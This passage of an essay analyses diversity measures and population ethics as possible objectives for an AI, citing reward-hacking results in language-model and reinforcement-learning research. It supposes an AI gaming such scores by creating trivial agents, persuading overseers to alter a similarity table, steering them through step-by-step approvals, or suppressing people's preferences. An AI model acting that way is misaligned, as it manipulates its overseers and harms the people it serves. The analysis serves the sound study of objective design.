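| 0.1 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
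| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Suppose a million minimal agents each want their lamp in a different shade of blue. D is 1,000,000 if the shades count as wholly different, but only about 1.01 if each pair of shades has a similarity of 0.99. An AI therefore gains almost nothing from trivial variants, provided that somebody has recognized them as trivial and assigned them a high similarity.

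The limit holds even when some kinds are more common than others. If every pair has a similarity of at least z, no kind can have an ordinariness below z, so D can't exceed 1/z. But if an AI could keep finding kinds that the similarity matrix rated as wholly unlike all the others, D would have no limit.

### The most diverse mixture

Leinster and Meckes ask which shares maximize D when someone has a fixed list of kinds and can choose how common each is. They prove that, as long as similarities are symmetric, at least one mixture maximizes D for every q at once, even though different values of q can rank mixtures differently. The maximum value of D is also the same for every q.

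As in the simple case, all the kinds present in a maximizing mixture are equally ordinary, so the type of average makes no difference. A mixture that is best for one q above 0 is best for every q. The argument about what q means therefore matters less for an AI with full control over the shares than for an ecologist comparing two forests. It matters again if the AI has only a few mixtures to choose from.

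The most diverse mixture usually has unequal shares. Leinster and Meckes describe a pond with one species of newt and two species of frog. The frogs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to the newt. Equal shares would make the pond two-thirds frog. The most diverse pond has 47.8% newts and 26.1% of each frog species, which is close to the shares it would have if the frogs were a single species.

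Sometimes the best share for a kind is zero, so a diversity maximizer can have a reason to eliminate it. Leinster and Meckes admit that this may sound shocking to ecologists, and defend it with a forest that has one species of oak and ten species of pine, all equally common. Adding an eleventh, equally common species of pine makes the forest even more dominated by pine, so it seems reasonable for diversity to fall. Someone who starts with all eleven pine species can therefore raise diversity by removing one. If each pair of pine species has a similarity of 0.9 and none resembles the oak, removing one raises D at q = 2 from 1.30 to 1.32.

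That example keeps the remaining species equally common. A maximizer that fully controlled the shares would do better to keep all eleven pine species in small numbers and make about 48% of the forest oak. Kinds disappear from the best mixture for a different reason, which is easier to see with three preferences. Suppose some villagers want silence in the evenings, some want loud dancing and some want quiet music. Silence and dancing have nothing in common, and quiet music has a similarity of 0.6 to each.

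D at q = 2 is 1.67 with equal shares, and 2 with half silence, half dancing and no quiet music. In the second mixture, silence and dancing each have an ordinariness of 0.5, while quiet music would have 0.6, so bringing back even a little of it would lower diversity. Quiet music, the compromise, disappears because it resembles both extremes. The AI could remove it without physically harming anyone. Since D counts only satisfied preferences, the AI could leave every wish for quiet music unfulfilled, or persuade those villagers to want something else.

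Leinster and Meckes show that every best mixture keeps all the kinds if and only if two conditions hold. First, the matrix Z must be positive definite, meaning that Σ xᵢ Zᵢⱼ xⱼ is above zero for every list of numbers x that aren't all zero. Second, there must be a positive weight wⱼ for each kind such that Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ wⱼ = 1 for every kind i. (Slightly weaker conditions guarantee that at least one best mixture keeps them all.) In the village, silence and dancing have weights of 1.43, but quiet music has a weight of −0.71, so the second condition fails.

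Two simpler conditions are each enough to guarantee that no kind disappears. One is that each kind's similarities to all the others add up to less than 1. The other is that the similarities come from a tree, as when species in the same genus are more alike than species that share only a family. Quiet music meets neither condition, because its similarities add up to 1.2 and it is close to two kinds that aren't close to each other.

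Leinster and Meckes reply to the ecologists that anyone who wants to keep every species is assuming that the distinctions between species are very valuable, and should express this by choosing low similarities. But in an AI's objective, low similarities can make variants worth adding again. With 1,001 equally similar kinds, the first condition requires similarities below 0.001, which raises the limit on D above 1,000. Arranging preferences in a tree would avoid this conflict, but they don't obviously form one, because a wish for a quiet concert in a garden belongs with both the wishes for music and the wishes for gardens.

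### Distances and attributes

Economists have developed two other approaches, mostly to decide which species to conserve. *On Diversity* (Weitzman 1992) calculates the value of a collection from the distances between its members. In the simplest version, each new member increases the total by its distance from the nearest member already included. But the total can depend on the order in which members are added. If three kinds are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, adding them from left to right gives 1 + 1 = 2, while adding them in the order 0, 2, 1 gives 2 + 1 = 3.

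As Nehring and Puppe explain, Weitzman showed that the order can matter unless, among any three kinds, the two greatest distances are equal. This condition holds for distances along an evolutionary tree but not for points on a line. Weitzman also proposed a more general rule, but under it a kind can add more diversity to a larger collection than to a smaller one, which seems backwards.

In *What to Preserve*, a paper on crane conservation, Weitzman says a planner can always add direct benefits to the value of diversity, "with predictable consequences". Waser's rule would do roughly this if "equally" meant a sum. Weitzman also warns that the right unit of analysis isn't always clear. For preferences, the corresponding problem is deciding what counts as a kind.

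*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) starts from attributes instead. Each attribute has a value, and the diversity of a collection is the total value of the attributes that at least one member has. In an example with made-up values, a whale and a rhinoceros each have features of their own worth 5, and being a mammal is worth another 3. A shark has features of its own worth 8. The whale and the shark together are worth 16, but the whale and the rhinoceros are worth only 13, because being a mammal counts once. A new member never lowers the total, and the larger the collection is, the less a new member can add.

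Nehring and Puppe call this an absolute conception of diversity. They contrast it with the relative conception behind the Hill numbers, on which adding copies can make a collection less diverse. On the absolute conception, an AI never gains by eliminating a kind, so it has no reason to eliminate quiet music. But one example of each attribute is enough, so a world with one satisfied wish for a harpsichord and a billion for bread gets the same diversity score as a world with half a billion of each.

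Ammann and Puppe (2024), in *Preference Diversity*, apply the attribute approach to people's preferences, which they represent as rankings of a fixed list of options. With ten options there are 3,628,800 possible rankings without ties. How many of these a group needs for maximum diversity depends on which attributes count:

- If the only attribute is which option comes first, ten people are enough.
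- If the attributes are comparisons such as "ranks tea above coffee", two people with exactly opposite rankings are enough, however many options there are.
- If every distinct ranking is its own attribute, the group needs all 3,628,800.

Ammann and Puppe consider the second version too coarse to be a complete measure. The third counts trivial variants as diversity, since it treats two people who differ only over their ninth and tenth choices as wholly different. Ammann and Puppe also study several intermediate versions, such as one based on how many places apart two options are. They acknowledge that ignoring how many people hold each ranking is a major limitation.

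### Conditions a measure should meet

One way to choose among the many diversity measures is to list the conditions any acceptable measure must meet and see which measures meet them. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) does this for collections with a fixed number of objects and a known distance between each pair, and proposes three conditions. Monotonicity requires diversity to rise whenever some distances grow and none shrink. Uniqueness requires diversity to rise when an object that differs from all the others replaces a duplicate. Continuity requires small changes in distance to have only small effects on diversity.

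They tested 14 existing measures, many of them from machine learning, and none met all three conditions. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between pairs | yes | no | yes |
| Smallest distance between any pair | no | no | yes |
| Share of objects that are distinct | no | yes | no |
| Vendi Score (entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues) | no | no | yes |
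| Leinster and Cobbold's measure | yes | no | yes |

Some of these failures would be serious in an optimizer. For example, the average distance between 16 points in a square is greatest when four points sit in each corner. An AI that maximized average distance between preferences would favour a few extremes and ignore everything in between. The smallest distance between any two objects falls to zero as soon as two are identical, so it can't distinguish a collection with one duplicate from a collection with hundreds. Mironov and Prokhorenkova note that it still works well as a target for optimization, because raising it pushes the closest objects apart. But that doesn't help much if two villagers already want exactly the same thing and the AI can't change what either of them wants.

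The failure of Leinster and Cobbold's measure is more debatable. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place three objects on a circle, with the middle one 1.1 radians from one end and 0.4 from the other, and use the cosine of the angle between two objects as their similarity. Turning the middle object into a copy of its nearer neighbour raises the measured diversity from 1.53 to 1.70 at q = 2. Diversity rose at every q they tried between 0 and 100.

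This is essentially the quiet music case again. Leinster and Meckes think it reasonable for diversity to rise when a kind that resembles the others disappears, while Mironov and Prokhorenkova consider this a defect. They disagree partly because they want diversity for different purposes. Mironov and Prokhorenkova use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably, and have in mind tasks like recommending films, where a varied list is more likely to include something that suits the user. A film halfway between two others might be just what the user wants, even though a second copy of either would be useless.

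Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that if a measure satisfies both uniqueness and continuity, it can't depend on which objects have duplicates. If 100 satisfied preferences fall into three kinds, such a measure must give the same score whether they split 98, 1 and 1 or 34, 33 and 33. The Hill number at q = 2, by contrast, is 1.04 for the first split and 3.00 for the second. No continuous measure can both penalize the dominance of one kind and guarantee that adding a new kind always scores higher than adding a duplicate. Hill numbers without similarity do both above q = 0, but only because they aren't continuous, which means they count a wish for a barely different shade of blue as an entirely new kind.

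An AI's objective seems to need both continuity and the requirement that splitting a kind into identical parts adds no diversity. Without them, the AI could raise measured diversity by adding trivial variants. Monotonicity is hard to reject too. Uniqueness is optional, and the choice depends on whether a world with 98 bread lovers and two others should count as less diverse than an evenly divided one. Waser's concern that neither numbers nor diversity should crowd out the other suggests that it should, which favours Leinster and Cobbold's measure despite its effect on compromises.

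A designer who prefers coverage also has a practical problem. Mironov and Prokhorenkova construct two measures that meet all three conditions. One finds, for each group size, the group whose pairwise distances have the largest product, and adds up these products. Both measures are NP-hard to compute, which means nobody knows an efficient way to calculate them for large collections. They might work for a list of 100 recommendations, but probably not for the preferences of a whole population. Mironov and Prokhorenkova leave open whether any measure meets the conditions and is also practical to compute.

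All these results are for a fixed number of objects. Mironov and Prokhorenkova set aside the question of how diversity should change with the number of objects, but an AI that can create agents and preferences can change that number at will.

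## Joining count and diversity: a worked example

The score must still combine a diversity index with N, and Waser's phrase "numbers and diversity equally" leaves the method unspecified. The two quantities have different units, since N counts preferences and D counts effective kinds.

### Three formulas

A designer could combine N and D in at least three ways:

- a product, N × D
- a weighted sum, N + wD, where w is the number of satisfied preferences that one more effective kind is worth
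- a sum over kinds, Σ f(nₖ), where nₖ is the number of satisfied preferences of kind k and f is concave, meaning that each further preference of the same kind adds less than the one before

The product of count and diversity is probably the closest match to "equally". Raising either quantity by 10% raises the score by 10%, and counting preferences in thousands divides every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. With the weighted sum, changing the units can change the ranking. "Equally" might suggest a w of 1, but if the designer then counted preferences in thousands, diversity would matter a thousand times more relative to count.

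The sum over kinds never mentions D, but it rewards diversity all the same. Suppose f is the square root. Since nₖ is N times the share pₖ,

Σ √nₖ = √N · Σ √pₖ = √(N × D)

where D is the Hill number of order q = 1/2. Square roots therefore rank worlds exactly as the product does at that q. Other powers shift the balance. If f(n) = n^a, with a between 0 and 1, the sum equals N^a × D^(1−a) at q = a, so a high a favours count and a low a favours diversity.

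### One budget, four strategies

Suppose an AI has 10,000 units of resources. People have preferences of 100 distinct kinds, with plenty of each, and satisfying one costs 10 units. Making a minimal agent and satisfying its only preference costs 2 units. For now, assume that different kinds have nothing in common, and that identical agents each count separately. The AI considers four strategies:

- **People.** It satisfies 1,000 human preferences, ten of each kind.
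- **Copies.** It makes 5,000 minimal agents that all want the same lamp lit.
- **Trivial variants.** It makes 5,000 minimal agents that each want a different numeral displayed, from 1 to 5,000.
- **Specimens.** It satisfies one human preference of each kind, for 1,000 units, and spends the other 9,000 on 4,500 identical minimal agents.

| Strategy | N | D at q = 0 | D at q = 2 | N × D at q = 0 | N × D at q = 2 | Sum of square roots |
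|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 316 |
| Copies | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 71 |
| Trivial variants | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000,000 | 25,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Specimens | 4,600 | 101 | 1.04 | 464,600 | 4,807 | 167 |

On N alone, copies score five times as much as people. When N is multiplied by D, people score twenty times as much as copies, so the diversity term stops the AI from filling the world with copies. But trivial variants then score 250 times as much as people, because a wish to see the numeral 4,012 adds as much diversity as a wish to learn the cello.

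More resources make this worse. There are only 100 human kinds, so a budget of B units scores 10B if spent on people (provided that B is at least 1,000) and B²/4 if spent on trivial variants. With a million units, the variants would score 25,000 times as much as people.

Under the specimen strategy, the AI satisfies only 100 of the 1,000 human preferences it could have satisfied, one of each kind. At q = 0 that is enough for full credit for diversity, and the strategy scores more than four times as much as serving people. At q = 2, the copies make up so much of the total that D falls almost to 1, and the score is slightly lower than for copies alone. The strategy scores lower than serving people once q is above about 0.31, so it also loses under the square-root score, which corresponds to q = 0.5.

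Serving only people isn't quite the best strategy even at q = 2. If the AI gives up satisfying two human preferences and makes ten lamp-wanting agents instead, N rises to 1,008, D to 100.98 and the product to 101,788. The lamp preferences become a 101st kind, about as common as each of the others. With square roots, the best mixture is about 952 human preferences and 238 identical minimal agents, which raises the score from 316 to 324. Most people could probably accept either result.

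### Adding instead of multiplying

Under the weighted sum, people score 1,000 + 100w and copies score 5,000 + w. People score higher only if 99w is more than 4,000, so w must exceed about 40. With w at 1, copies score 5,001 and people score 1,100.

The required weight also depends on the budget. With a million units, people score 100,000 + 100w and copies score 500,000 + w, so people win only if w exceeds about 4,040. A weight that protects people at first could therefore fail once the AI has more resources. The product of count and diversity has no such threshold, and people still score twenty times as high as copies.

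Trivial variants score 5,000 + 5,000w and beat people on both terms, so they outscore people at any positive weight w. The same is true of specimens at q = 0, which score 4,600 + 101w.

Researchers face a small version of this choice when they train language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward. Training for quality alone tends to make a model repeat the same answer, so some methods also reward variety. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply the two rewards because their scales differ and adding them can lead the model to pursue one at the expense of the other. *GARDO* (2025) takes the same approach with image generators, partly to stop them from producing bizarre images just to score as diverse.

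Addition can work if the scales match. When Li and colleagues standardized both rewards before adding them, their model won 53.2% of comparisons on one benchmark, compared with 55.2% with multiplication and 48.7% with no diversity reward. On creative writing, addition did very slightly better than multiplication. But standardizing requires knowing the usual range of each score, and an AI that can create millions of agents can push N far outside that range.

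Rewarding diversity too strongly can also lower quality. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) added a weighted diversity term to the reward. When they lowered a constant that dampens this term from 1 to 0.1, the share of distinct words in the answers rose from 0.28 to 0.57, but the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. With half the weight on diversity, the same change lowered quality only from 6.47 to 6.04.

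### Adding similarity to the toy world

Trivial variants score highest because the measure counts wanting 17 and wanting 18 as completely different preferences. Similarity-sensitive diversity corrects this. For n kinds that all have the same similarity z to one another, D = n/(1 + (n − 1)z). With z = 0.99, 5,000 numerals have a D of 1.01, and N × D falls from 25,000,000 to about 5,050. People, at 100,000, now score much higher than the numerals.

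But human wants are somewhat alike too, and the same formula applies to them. The table shows how the score for serving people changes as the similarity between each pair of human kinds rises. The score to beat is 5,050.

| Similarity between human kinds | D | N × D | Do people win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100,000 | yes |
| 0.1 | 9.17 | 9,174 | yes |
| 0.18 | 5.31 | 5,313 | yes |
| 0.2 | 4.81 | 4,808 | no |
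| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1,980 | no |

People lose once the similarity reaches about 0.19. The minimal agents are five times as numerous, so people need roughly five times the diversity to compensate, and a modest resemblance among 100 kinds is enough to bring their diversity below that. Even if all the numerals counted as identical, the threshold would rise only from 0.190 to 0.192.

Using a single similarity for every pair is harsh, since some wants resemble each other more than others do. Leinster and Meckes give an example in which species of different genera in the same family have a similarity of 0.5 and species of different families have 0. Suppose human wants form ten families of ten kinds, with the same similarities of 0.5 within a family and 0 between families. Then D is 18.2, and people win with 18,182. But if wants from different families have a similarity of 0.2, perhaps because they all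 belong to one species, D falls to 4.3 and people lose with 4,255.

Accounting for similarity does not rule out the specimens strategy at q = 0. If human kinds have nothing in common, the strategy still scores 464,600, because its minimal agents already counted as one kind. The designer therefore has to choose the right q as well. Once q is high enough to rule out specimens, the similarity table determines whether the AI serves people or makes 5,000 agents that like numerals.

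### Who fills in the table

*Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, a forum post, argues that the least harmful thing for a maximizer to maximize is the diversity of states in the universe. The post recognizes the danger of trivial variety. It describes blue dogs as very similar to each other, and cats as closer to dogs than to chairs. These comparisons rely on distances in "a sort of semantic space", but the post does not explain who would measure them. It also rates the string 0123456789 as more diverse than 1010101010.

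In machine learning, the distances often come from another model. Chen and colleagues use an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Switching embedding models made little difference in their tests, but they describe their reliance on embeddings as a limitation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on human judgments about whether two answers mean the same thing. For mathematics, the judgments came from a language model, and the classifier matched them on 89% of 200 test examples.

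Human judgment doesn't settle every case either. Li and colleagues described two of their trained model's answers as meaningfully distinct when it recommended the same wallet maker for different reasons, but a shopper who wanted a second place to look might disagree.

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of the same form for repeated attempts at a problem. If k attempts have a correlation of ρ in whether they succeed, they are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 attempts are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones. *UpSkill* calls this crude, but anyone can estimate ρ by marking the answers. A similar independent check would help with preferences, but there is no answer key that shows how much a wish for a garden has in common with a wish for a child.

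Sometimes the agent affects the distances. Skill discovery methods train simulated robots to develop many different behaviours without a set task, and *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) compares the distances they use. One method measures physical distance between states, while another bases distance on how often the agent has visited them. The second method's designers chose this to encourage visits to unfamiliar states, but it means that the agent's behaviour changes the measure that rewards it.

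In the toy world, suppose the table starts out favourable to people, with human kinds at 0 and numerals at 0.99. An AI could gain by persuading its overseers to lower the similarity of numerals below about 0.05. Or it could look for mistakes in the existing table. If it found 21 easily satisfied wants that the table listed as wholly unlike each other, such as wants for a lit lamp, a ringing bell and a warm stone, it could divide 5,000 minimal agents among them and score 105,000. That is more than it would score by serving people, and it requires no influence over anyone.

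### Diversity scores that machines have gamed

Machine learning systems have already exploited mistakes of this sort. Chen and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers and for diversity. The model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text. After working out how many coins a girl had, for example, it wrote an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of 5. The answer had already earned the reward for correctness, so the extra text could raise diversity without reducing that reward.

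They tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the answer and the question. The model then added text that was only superficially related to the question. Asked about the lunch breaks of a man named Bobby, it gave the right answer and then invented a problem about Bobby's dog. The model stopped adding such text only when they used a reward model, a separate network that judged the quality of the whole response.

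Li and colleagues found similar padding when they replaced their classifier with a cruder measure, the share of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. The model often switched languages or added reflections on how hard the problem was. In one case it gave its answer and then wrote about what it had learned and how it would rate itself. Its accuracy on a single attempt, averaged over four mathematics competitions, was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for a model trained with no diversity reward and 26.9% for one trained with the classifier.

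The closest parallel to trivial variants comes from skill discovery. Many methods reward an agent when a second program, the discriminator, can identify which skill the agent is using from its behaviour. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* that even minor differences can earn the full reward if the discriminator can detect them, and *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) makes the same point. For example, a robot could satisfy such an objective by standing still in a hundred slightly different poses.

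The obvious remedy is to reward large differences instead of detectable ones. Rho and colleagues tried METRA, a leading method of this type, on a simulated human body with 69 controls. The body's joints moved at random, and its arms, legs, torso and head made unrelated movements. These movements may well be very different from one another, but nobody has a use for them. Rho and colleagues' own method first learns from 20 recorded human movements, including walking, running and punching, then looks for new skills related to them. This works better, but only because people have supplied examples of movements worth making.

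Measures of distance can also give high scores to answers concentrated on a few options that are far apart. Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend a city 100 times. A model trained only for quality chose Tokyo 97 times. One trained for a high average distance between answers named four cities, but 85 of its 100 recommendations were New Orleans or Asheville. A third model, trained on a measure that penalizes clusters, named eleven cities. At q = 2, the effective number of cities was 1.06 for the first model, 2.64 for the second and 3.42 for the third.

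Novelty rewards have a related weakness called the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict may stop in front of a television showing static, because static is always unpredictable. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, trace the problem back to 1991 and describe it as still open. In one test in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with random noise as an agent pursuing a goal, and kept returning to the room after it had found the goal. It also visited 91% of the possible states, against 36% for the other agent, so it would have looked like the better explorer on coverage alone.

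That agent could not control the noise, but *CIG* (2026) describes a harder test in which the agent can trigger it. In two of the environments, the visible floor changes to new random colours whenever the agent uses its "drop" action. An agent that only maximized prediction error could in principle earn unlimited reward by repeating this action, without exploring. Creating minimal agents with new numerals is similar, since the AI can make another at any time to add diversity.

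Hou and colleagues propose rewarding the agent for improving its predictions instead of for being surprised. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, which it can't learn to predict. This works well for exploration, where the purpose of novelty is to learn. It is hard to apply to preferences unless the designer can name a purpose that varied preferences serve.

### Giving diversity credit only to good answers

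Another common fix is a quality gate, which withholds the diversity reward from answers that aren't good enough. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gives the reward only to correct answers and caps its size, on the grounds that diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness on hard problems. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sets a quality threshold for each question, calculated from five answers by the original model, and rewards answers above it for their distance from the nearest other answer. It also penalizes excessive length, language switching and faulty formatting, which a model might use to fake diversity.

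Joining count and diversity seems to work. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, up from 18 before training, and its average score on seven tests of general ability rose by 10.3 percentage points. The 40 shades are welcome because the user asked for shades of blue, but an AI that created 40 agents to want those shades would be producing trivial variants.

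A gate in the toy world would have to cover N as well as D. Suppose minimal agents add nothing to D but still count towards N. Trivial variants then score zero, because none of their kinds count towards D. But the specimen strategy now has an N of 4,600 and a D of 100, so it scores 460,000. It gets this score at every q, including the higher values that had ruled it out, because the copies no longer dilute the diversity of the human specimens.

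If the gate covers both terms, specimens score 100 × 100 = 10,000 and serving people wins with 100,000. But the designer then has to decide whose wants count, and much of the appeal of Waser's rule was that it included everyone's.

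## Creating new agents to raise the score

Counting only human preferences would stop an AI from raising its score by creating minimal agents, but it would also exclude any new being whose life was worth having. The alternative is to count new agents and choose a formula for how much each one adds. Philosophers have developed such formulas, called population axiologies, for questions such as how many children people should have and how much human extinction would matter. *Population Ethics*, a survey on utilitarianism.net, sets out the main ones.

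In the formulas below, n is the number of agents in a world and Q is their average welfare. Unless stated otherwise, an agent's welfare is the number of its satisfied preferences minus the number of its frustrated ones. A minimal agent therefore has a welfare of 1 if its lamp is lit and −1 if it is not.

### The total view

The total view values a world at n × Q. A world of 100 agents with a welfare of 10 each scores 1,000, as does one of 200 agents with 5 each. As with Waser's N, an AI can raise the total by creating agents with satisfied preferences, but unlike N, the total falls when preferences are frustrated.

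In the toy world, a human preference takes 10 units to satisfy and a minimal agent takes 2, so the AI would again choose minimal agents and would stop only when it had nothing left to turn into them. It would also gain by taking resources away from people. Withdrawing 10 units from a villager turns a satisfied preference into a frustrated one and lowers the total by 2, but using those units to make five minimal agents raises it by 5.

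*Population Ethics* notes that the total view doesn't always favour the largest population, because crowding can reduce everyone's quality of life so much that the total falls. This is a sensible caution about people who share a planet, but it is less reassuring about agents that need only a lit lamp, since crowding is less likely to make them worse off.

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit compares two rates of population growth, the faster of which leads to more people who are all worse off. The repugnant conclusion is the extreme case of this trade-off. In Parfit's original wording, quoted in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), it holds that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is a much larger imaginable population that would be better, other things being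 equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

A larger but worse-off population can have the higher total even when both populations are small. Sakamoto's *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2022) compares ten people with a welfare of 10 to 101 people with a welfare of 1. The second group has the higher total, 101 to 100. Similarly, ten billion people with 1,000 satisfied preferences each have a total of 10 trillion, which 10 trillion and one minimal agents with one satisfied preference each would exceed. If, for illustration, the people required 100 trillion units of resources and the minimal agents only 20 trillion, the AI would reach the worse-off population first.

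### Adding people one step at a time

The obvious response is to reject the total view, but Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox leads to the same place without assuming it. An ethics handout from Pomona College (2021) puts numbers on the steps:

1. World A has 100 people with a quality of life of 1.0.
2. World A+ has the same 100 people, just as well off, and another 100 with a quality of 0.4. The newcomers have lives worth living and nobody has lost anything, so A+ does not seem worse than A.
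3. World B has 200 people with a quality of 0.8. Compared with A+, the total rises from 140 to 160, the average rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and everyone is equal. B therefore seems better than A+.

If B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B is better than A, even though everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes that this inference assumes any two populations are comparable. Anyone who accepts the inference can repeat the steps, each time doubling the population and reducing its quality by a fifth. After 20 rounds there are about 105 million people with a quality of 0.012.

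An AI could follow this route even if its overseers had to approve every move. It could propose adding some contented agents without making anyone worse off, then propose sharing resources more equally, and the overseers might reasonably agree to both each time. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, warns that human feedback is a limited safeguard because people can easily make chains of decisions with troubling consequences.

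### The average view

The average view values a world at its average welfare, Q, regardless of the number of agents. Extra agents with low welfare lower the score, which blocks the repugnant conclusion. But if welfare is the share of an agent's preferences that are satisfied, as when every agent has the same total weight, creating minimal agents is an easy way to raise the average. Ten people with 80% of their preferences satisfied have an average of 0.8. Adding 990 minimal agents with their lamps lit raises the average to (8 + 990)/1,000, or 0.998, although none of the ten people has gained anything.

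The AI can also raise the average by removing people. If nine of the ten have 85% of their preferences satisfied and the tenth has 35%, leaving him out raises the average from 80% to 85%. Killing him would achieve this if only living agents count. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider the most plausible version to be the one that counts everyone who ever lives. In that version, his life stays in the average, and killing him would only frustrate more of his preferences. To raise the average by removing people, the AI would have to prevent people like him from being born.

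Averaging has other problems when welfare is measured as satisfied minus frustrated preferences. In a world with one person in agony, creating a million people in very slightly less agony would raise the average. Averaging also leads to the "sadistic conclusion" that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare. In Sakamoto's example, ten people have a welfare of 10 each. Adding 100 people with a welfare of 1 lowers the average to 1.82, while adding one person with a welfare of −1 lowers it only to 9. If an averaging AI started with the same ten people and had to create either 100 minimal agents with lit lamps or one with a dark lamp, it would create the one with the dark lamp.

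In one respect the average view seems better suited to an AI that is supposed to help people. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with a welfare of 1. An agent can either raise all of them to 2 or create any number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. Creating people is better on the total view if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them, but it is never better on the average view, because no number of people at 1.5 can bring the average up to 2.

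### Averaging over everyone who has ever lived

That advantage depends on there being nobody else. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view behaves very differently when there is a large background population, meaning agents whose number and welfare stay the same whatever the decision-maker does. Suppose there are Z of them, with an average welfare of c, and an AI adds n agents whose welfare sums to T. The new average is

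(Zc + T)/(Z + n) = c + (T − nc)/(Z + n)

If Z is far larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the AI does best by maximizing T − nc. This is the total view with c subtracted for each new agent.

The real background population is large if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, based on 10¹¹ alive at a time and a tenth of them dying each year. When they weight each animal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the figure falls to about 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the number of people alive today. They suggest these animals' average welfare was probably close to zero, since most were small and many died young, but they admit this is speculative.

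When c is zero, the penalty disappears and the average view leads to nearly the same choices as the total view. Raising ten billion people from 1 to 2 adds ten billion to the sum, while creating seven billion people at 1.5 adds 10.5 billion, so the averaging AI now prefers to create people. If c is slightly negative, the AI raises its score even by creating agents with slightly more frustrated preferences than satisfied ones.

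The incentive to make minimal agents also lasts longer. In the example with ten people, the first 990 agents raised the average share by 0.198, and another 9,000 would raise it by only 0.0018. With a background of 10¹⁷ agents with half their preferences satisfied, the 9,000 would add about nine times as much as the 990. The gains would shrink noticeably only once the number of new agents approached the number of mammals that have ever lived.

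Tarsney and Thomas identify two uncomfortable consequences. With some background populations, adding a huge population of lives barely worth living is better than adding any given population of excellent lives. With others, adding a huge population with positive welfare is worse than adding a population in misery. The average view implies both. A view that adds up a value for each life has to accept only one of the original versions of these conclusions.

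A designer could restrict the average to the AI's causal future, which excludes everyone the AI can no longer affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can put an agent in conflict with its successors. Their example has two agents choosing at different times, but one AI could face both choices. At noon, it must create either an agent with a welfare of 0 who lives only until evening, or an agent with a welfare of −1 who lives only after that. In the evening, it must create either three agents with a welfare of 5 each or one with a welfare of 6.

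If the AI chose the neutral agent at noon, it will choose the agent with 6 in the evening, because no other agent counts toward the average by then. Calculated at noon, the average for that sequence is 3. If the AI chose the frustrated agent, it will choose the three agents with 5 in the evening, because that gives an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. The AI therefore creates the frustrated agent at noon to influence its own later decision. Creating the neutral agent and then the three agents with 5 would have given a higher average, whether calculated at noon or in the evening. An AI that could bind itself in advance might avoid the problem, but it would then no longer be choosing by the average of the future it faces at each decision.

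### Charging a fee for each new agent

Critical-level views deliberately subtract a fixed amount of welfare, c, for each agent. They value a world at n × (Q − c), where n is the number of agents and Q is their average welfare, so a new agent must have welfare above c to improve the world. The total view is the special case in which c is zero.

If c is 10, a minimal agent with its lamp lit scores 1 − 10 = −9, so the AI has no reason to make one. But an agent with 1,000 trivial wishes that all come true scores 1,000 − 10 = 990, so the AI still fills the world with trivial satisfied preferences, but in fewer agents. Giving every agent the same total weight would prevent this, but a minimal agent whose only wish comes true would then have a welfare of 1, the same as a person who gets everything they want, so any critical level that excludes the minimal agent would also exclude the person.

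A positive critical level also leads to a severe form of the sadistic conclusion. If c is 10, adding 100 people who each have nine satisfied preferences and no frustrated ones lowers the score by 100. Adding one person with 50 more frustrated preferences than satisfied ones lowers it by only 60, so an AI choosing between the two would create the frustrated person. With a higher critical level, adding people with even better lives would lower the score.

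The economist Yew-Kwang Ng's number-dampened view is a compromise between the total and average views. It values a world at Q × f(n), where Q is the average value per agent and f(n) rises with the number of agents but levels off towards a maximum. This is close to the total view for small populations and close to the average view for large ones, where any such formula has the problems of averaging. Tarsney and Thomas show that a large background population also turns it into a critical-level view.

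The table compares the four views in the toy world, with the same budget and prices as before. Trivial wishes cost 2 units each, however many agents hold them. The last column uses f(n) = 1,000n/(n + 1,000).

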